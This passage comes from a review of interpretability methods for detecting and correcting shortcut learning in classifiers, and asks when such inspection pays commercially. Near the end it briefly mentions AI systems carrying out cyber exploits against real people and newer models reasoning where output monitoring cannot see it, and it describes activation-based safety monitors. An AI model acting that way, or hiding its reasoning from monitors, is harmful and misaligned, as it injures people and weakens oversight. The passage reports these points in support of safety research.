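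Concept directions raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag when the researchers tested for it. But when the researchers tested only a list of medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal models. A third approach, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, also depended on starting from an image that contained the cue.

In the user study, however, the explanations did shift participants' opinions in the right direction. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a hint rated the faulty model 3 out of 5 and the normal one 4, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Even so, a rating of 3 would not be low enough to keep a company from releasing the product.

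Altered images may reveal some hidden cues better than heatmaps do. If a classifier judges follicles by their size, a heatmap highlights the follicle, which looks reasonable. An altered image shows the follicle growing or shrinking while its cell layers stay the same, which points to the error. Bender and colleagues found that the altered images changed the follicle's size before correction and its cells afterwards. For the blond-hair classifier, the altered images added or removed make-up. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers already knew the cues, and nobody has measured how often someone who didn't would spot them.

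In Delzer and Bender's study, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by cues the researchers were not looking for. In Camelyon17, where they were looking for the colour cast, it grouped images with a black bar that appeared in only one class. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. The researchers counted these results as failures because they needed labels for the cue they had chosen, but a developer with no particular cue in mind might have found both useful. The researchers did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

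Two audits from 2026 attempt a more systematic search. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for regions of an image that a model uses as shortcuts. They train two extra models, one that predicts a sensitive attribute such as gender and one that performs the original task after training on roughly balanced data. They divide each image into a grid and rank the cells by attribution for all three models. The shortcut score for an image is

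ρ = corr(r_task, r_attribute)

where r_task and r_attribute are what remains of the audited model's ranking and the attribute model's ranking after subtracting whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict. A high score means that the audited model looks where the attribute model looks, for reasons the task doesn't explain. Clustering the results shows which kinds of image have which pattern, and some clusters had much higher error rates than others. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between groups.

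The audit works on fixed models and can direct a reviewer to the riskiest images. But it requires a named attribute, so it shows where a suspected cue acts and cannot reveal one nobody has considered. It also requires a balanced model for the same task, and a developer who has one might use it instead of the audited one.

The audio audit, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, comes closer to open-ended discovery. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Their program needs no access to the classifier's internals. To explain a decision, it silences short segments of a recording and measures the effect on the classifier's output. It keeps the tenth of the recording that affects the output most, and six audio-language models describe it. Another language model looks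 for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and the program reports a concept if it appears in the descriptions from at least three of the six models.

The audit clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and female speech, which it called "speaking". It raised no false alarms about the planted cues, but it did list other sounds. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, these included "beep", apparently from music cut off abruptly, and "explosion", apparently from a misheard burst of clapping. A developer who didn't know which cue, if any, had been planted would have to investigate those as well.

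The researchers did not repair any classifier, but they trained clean versions on recordings without the accompanying sound, which indicates how much a repair could gain. They measured recall averaged over the target sound and all other sounds, so guessing scores 0.5. On recordings of liquids without speech, the classifier that had learned the shortcut scored 0.58 and the clean one scored 0.83. For applause, birds and cars, the clean classifiers scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher, which is less than the margin of error.

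## How often inspection pays and who gains

Nobody knows how often looking inside a model turns up a shortcut worth fixing, because there is no register of inspections that found nothing. Researchers publish discoveries such as the horse tag and the asthma rule but not their inspections of networks that turned out to be fine, so the published cases are a selection of successes. Some successes are probably missing too, because a company that gains an advantage from a repair has little reason to tell its competitors.

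### What reviews have counted

In *Beyond Explaining* (2022), Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues reviewed methods that use explanations to improve models, and tested some on toy and realistic tasks. They concluded that the benefits can be significant but depend on the model, the dataset and the explanation method. They also observed that people seldom use explanation tools for anything beyond visualisation.

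The pattern is similar in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies. In 50 of them, explanations supported decisions, and in 24 they helped people judge whether a system was good enough. Only three studies, all from one group, used explanations to improve a model. They let physical therapists give feedback to a system for assessing rehabilitation. In another study, health experts could remove problematic risk functions from a model, much as physicians edited the pneumonia model. The review includes only studies with users, so it misses developers who debug models on their own.

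*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) uses "improved" for two different goals, better generalisation and better interpretability. Some of the improved models may only have become easier to explain, so counting them would not show how often inspection helps.

People who use these tools are more positive. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Debugging was a goal for 18, while only three mentioned regulatory compliance, which suggests that most wanted explanations for their own reasons. Fifteen said the explanations helped significantly and 11 said moderately. But 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations matched the model's behaviour or had assumed that they did. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution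 that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

They also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) started from a broader collection of over 18,000 papers and found that only 0.7% tested their explanations on people. The figures differ partly because the searches covered different papers. Both are low, so there is little evidence about how often a person with a heatmap or a list of features finds a real fault.

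### Planted cues and natural ones

None of these reviews counts how many gains came from planted cues, but the datasets that researchers use give some indication. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists 29 datasets for studying shortcuts. Nine are existing collections to which researchers added an obvious cue, such as a coloured patch. Researchers assembled the other 20 to contain a spurious correlation, often by resampling, combining or generating images. The list leaves out collections in which people discovered cues afterwards, such as the COVID-19 and skin images, because they are less suited to controlled studies. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means that most methods are validated on cues somebody already knew about.

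Much of the field works without inspection, according to the same survey. Ten of the 26 detection methods it lists are based on explanations. Of its 68 correction methods, six penalise a model's explanations and a few others use them in some other way.

In the experiments described earlier, gains of 25 to 40 percentage points mostly came from correcting cues that researchers had planted, or had strengthened through their choice of training data, as with the pasted birds and the biographies of professors and nurses. About a dozen corrections dealt with cues that arose naturally, and most of these gained between zero (the filter for harmful prompts) and 12 points (the hate-speech detector's false alarms). The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments use different measures.

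### When the explanation improves more than the model

A planted cue doesn't guarantee a large gain. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested several corrections on one set of planted cues. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. They also gave the training program an outline of each object, which it used in one of four ways:

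- **Sufficiency** trains the network on pictures that show only the object.
- **Uncertainty** discourages confident answers when the object is missing.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution outside the object.
- **Alignment** trains the attribution map to match the outline.

On pictures where the cue was random, sufficiency improved accuracy the most, by up to 4.8 points on average. The two methods that act on attribution gained at most 1.6 points, even though they raised the share of attribution falling on the object by up to 14 points. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training data had no cue, and the gains were small when the cue was weak. Sufficiency worked best on the corner square and on strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which stays on the object when everything else is removed.

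Even these modest figures are favourable to the corrections, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each one by the accuracy it gave on the test pictures with random cues. A developer without such pictures would have to guess the strength and would probably gain less.

To see what the networks relied on, they also compared accuracy on pictures showing only the object with accuracy on pictures showing only the cue:

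Φ = A_object − A_cue

A network that gets 80% right from the object alone and 30% from the cue alone has a Φ of 50 points. Combining all four methods seemed to work against the strongest corner square. The network relied more on the object by this measure, did better when the cue was random, and had attribution maps that highlighted the object more. But the maps became a worse guide to which pixels affected the network's output. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network itself.

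They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it. A developer who trains a network to produce sensible maps can no longer use those maps as independent evidence that the repair worked, and has to test the network's behaviour instead.

### What inspection takes

Expert time is hard to avoid because someone has to judge whether a cue is relevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that people are often reluctant to label or check large numbers of examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of interpretability tools need to understand a model's internals and learn specialised software, so people outside the field rarely adopt these tools when something simpler exists.

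Many corrections also need group labels. One pruning method removes parts of a network without anyone having to identify the cue first. But according to BIFOLD, it needs a clean subset of the data, and its developers are still working on how to avoid damaging useful neurons.

Tools for inspecting large language models often have to be trained separately for each model. For example, the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 required training two more language models. A tool may also not work for all uses of the same model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data but failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

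A fix can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the cue still helps. Several of the gains that Dembinsky and colleagues measured came with this loss, especially when the cue was strong.

### When inspection is worth its price

A simple formula shows what the commercial argument depends on. The expected value of inspecting a model before release is roughly

p · d · (1 − e) · L − C

where p is the chance that the model relies on a harmful shortcut, d is the chance that inspection finds it, e is the chance that an external test would have caught the failure anyway, L is the loss that an early repair avoids, and C is the price of inspection and repair. Suppose p is 20%, d is 50%, e is 60% and L is $1 million. Inspection is then worth up to $40,000. If no external data exist, e is zero and the figure rises to $100,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published measured values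 of p, d and e for any kind of product.

The commercial case for inspection is therefore strongest when a product's failures are expensive and there is no good external test. A company with images from only one hospital can inspect its model before a second hospital agrees to share data. An external test can also miss the problem, as it probably would have in the asthma case. The false alarms that ink caused in a marketed skin-cancer network are an example of an expensive failure.

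In many other cases, e is high. For example, external tests revealed the failures of the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors. The formula undervalues inspection in these cases, because a diagnosis can be useful even after a model fails a test. However, some corrections, such as balancing the data by hospital, don't require a diagnosis.

### Gains that customers cannot see

Fixing a shortcut seldom raises a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, so companies that compete on published scores have a reason to leave shortcuts alone. It would help to treat interpretation as a form of evaluation, as Lee and colleagues propose. Evaluators could then judge two models with the same score differently if one relied on sound evidence and the other on a shortcut.

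For this to work, claims about a model's internals would have to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. They would also have to be reproducible across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and to predict failures nobody has yet seen.

Lee and colleagues use a translation system that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish to illustrate the problem. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron determines the masculine form. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would make the system biased, or "man", which would not. No example from the training data can distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

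They rated four families of methods against the standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of these methods meets all three. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but a customer would be unwise to choose between two products using any of these methods alone. For now, a seller who wants credit for removing a shortcut would do better to show results on data without the cue, which a customer can check without understanding the model.

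### Who keeps the advantage

Once a cue is published, others can make the same repair. After researchers described the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, anyone training on it could leave those images out. Researchers can share tools too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by releasing their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. An advantage lasts longer when the fault is in a company's private data. Knowing that Anthropic had mismatched languages in some training examples helps a competitor only if the competitor's own data have the same fault.

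Orgad and colleagues note that most inspection methods require a model's weights and activations, which developers of the most powerful models usually keep private. As a result, usually only the developer can inspect such a model, even though a company that builds a product on it may bear much of the loss when a shortcut fails.

Most of the tools in the earlier cases also work on models not designed to be readable. The horse classifier, the chest X-ray networks, CLIP and Claude Opus 4.6 were all ordinary models for their time. A company can therefore build whatever model scores best and buy or develop inspection tools afterwards. If removing shortcuts is profitable, much of that profit is a reason to invest in good tools rather than in readable design.

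The readable pneumonia model is the best counterexample, because its developers could find and delete the asthma term without extra tools. When a readable model is as accurate as the alternatives, as this one was, using it avoids most of the work of inspection.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary improvements in network design have made neurons easier to understand as a side effect. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds widely, developers don't need a special incentive to build readable networks, but readability doesn't give them an advantage over one another either.

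### What developers do

None of the earlier cases includes a measurement of what the repair gained once the model was in use. The edited sepsis model and the edited versions of CLIP came closest, but their developers reported no results from actual use.

How companies direct their research is better documented. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

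Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on the commercial question. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. AI systems have also misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and someone has to investigate the causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

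Both companies evidently think inspection is worth funding, but this is weak evidence that removing shortcuts gives them a competitive advantage. Both teams describe their aim as safety, not accuracy in new markets. The closest link is Anthropic's work on tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause, which led it to the translated prompts behind the Russian replies. Neither change of priorities requires building models that are easier to interpret.

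Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it enables outside the field, and to compare it with alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They cite a benchmark on which those two methods often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They also describe a success in robotics that could be valuable even to developers who don't care about understanding how their models work. Researchers identified the training demonstrations that harmed performance and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

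Orgad and colleagues say such successes make up a fairly small fraction of the literature. They blame this partly on incentives, since reviewers accept papers on the strength of a new method alone and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. They think developers who mainly want better models need decisive evidence that the field's methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and they acknowledge that many lines of research do not yet have it.
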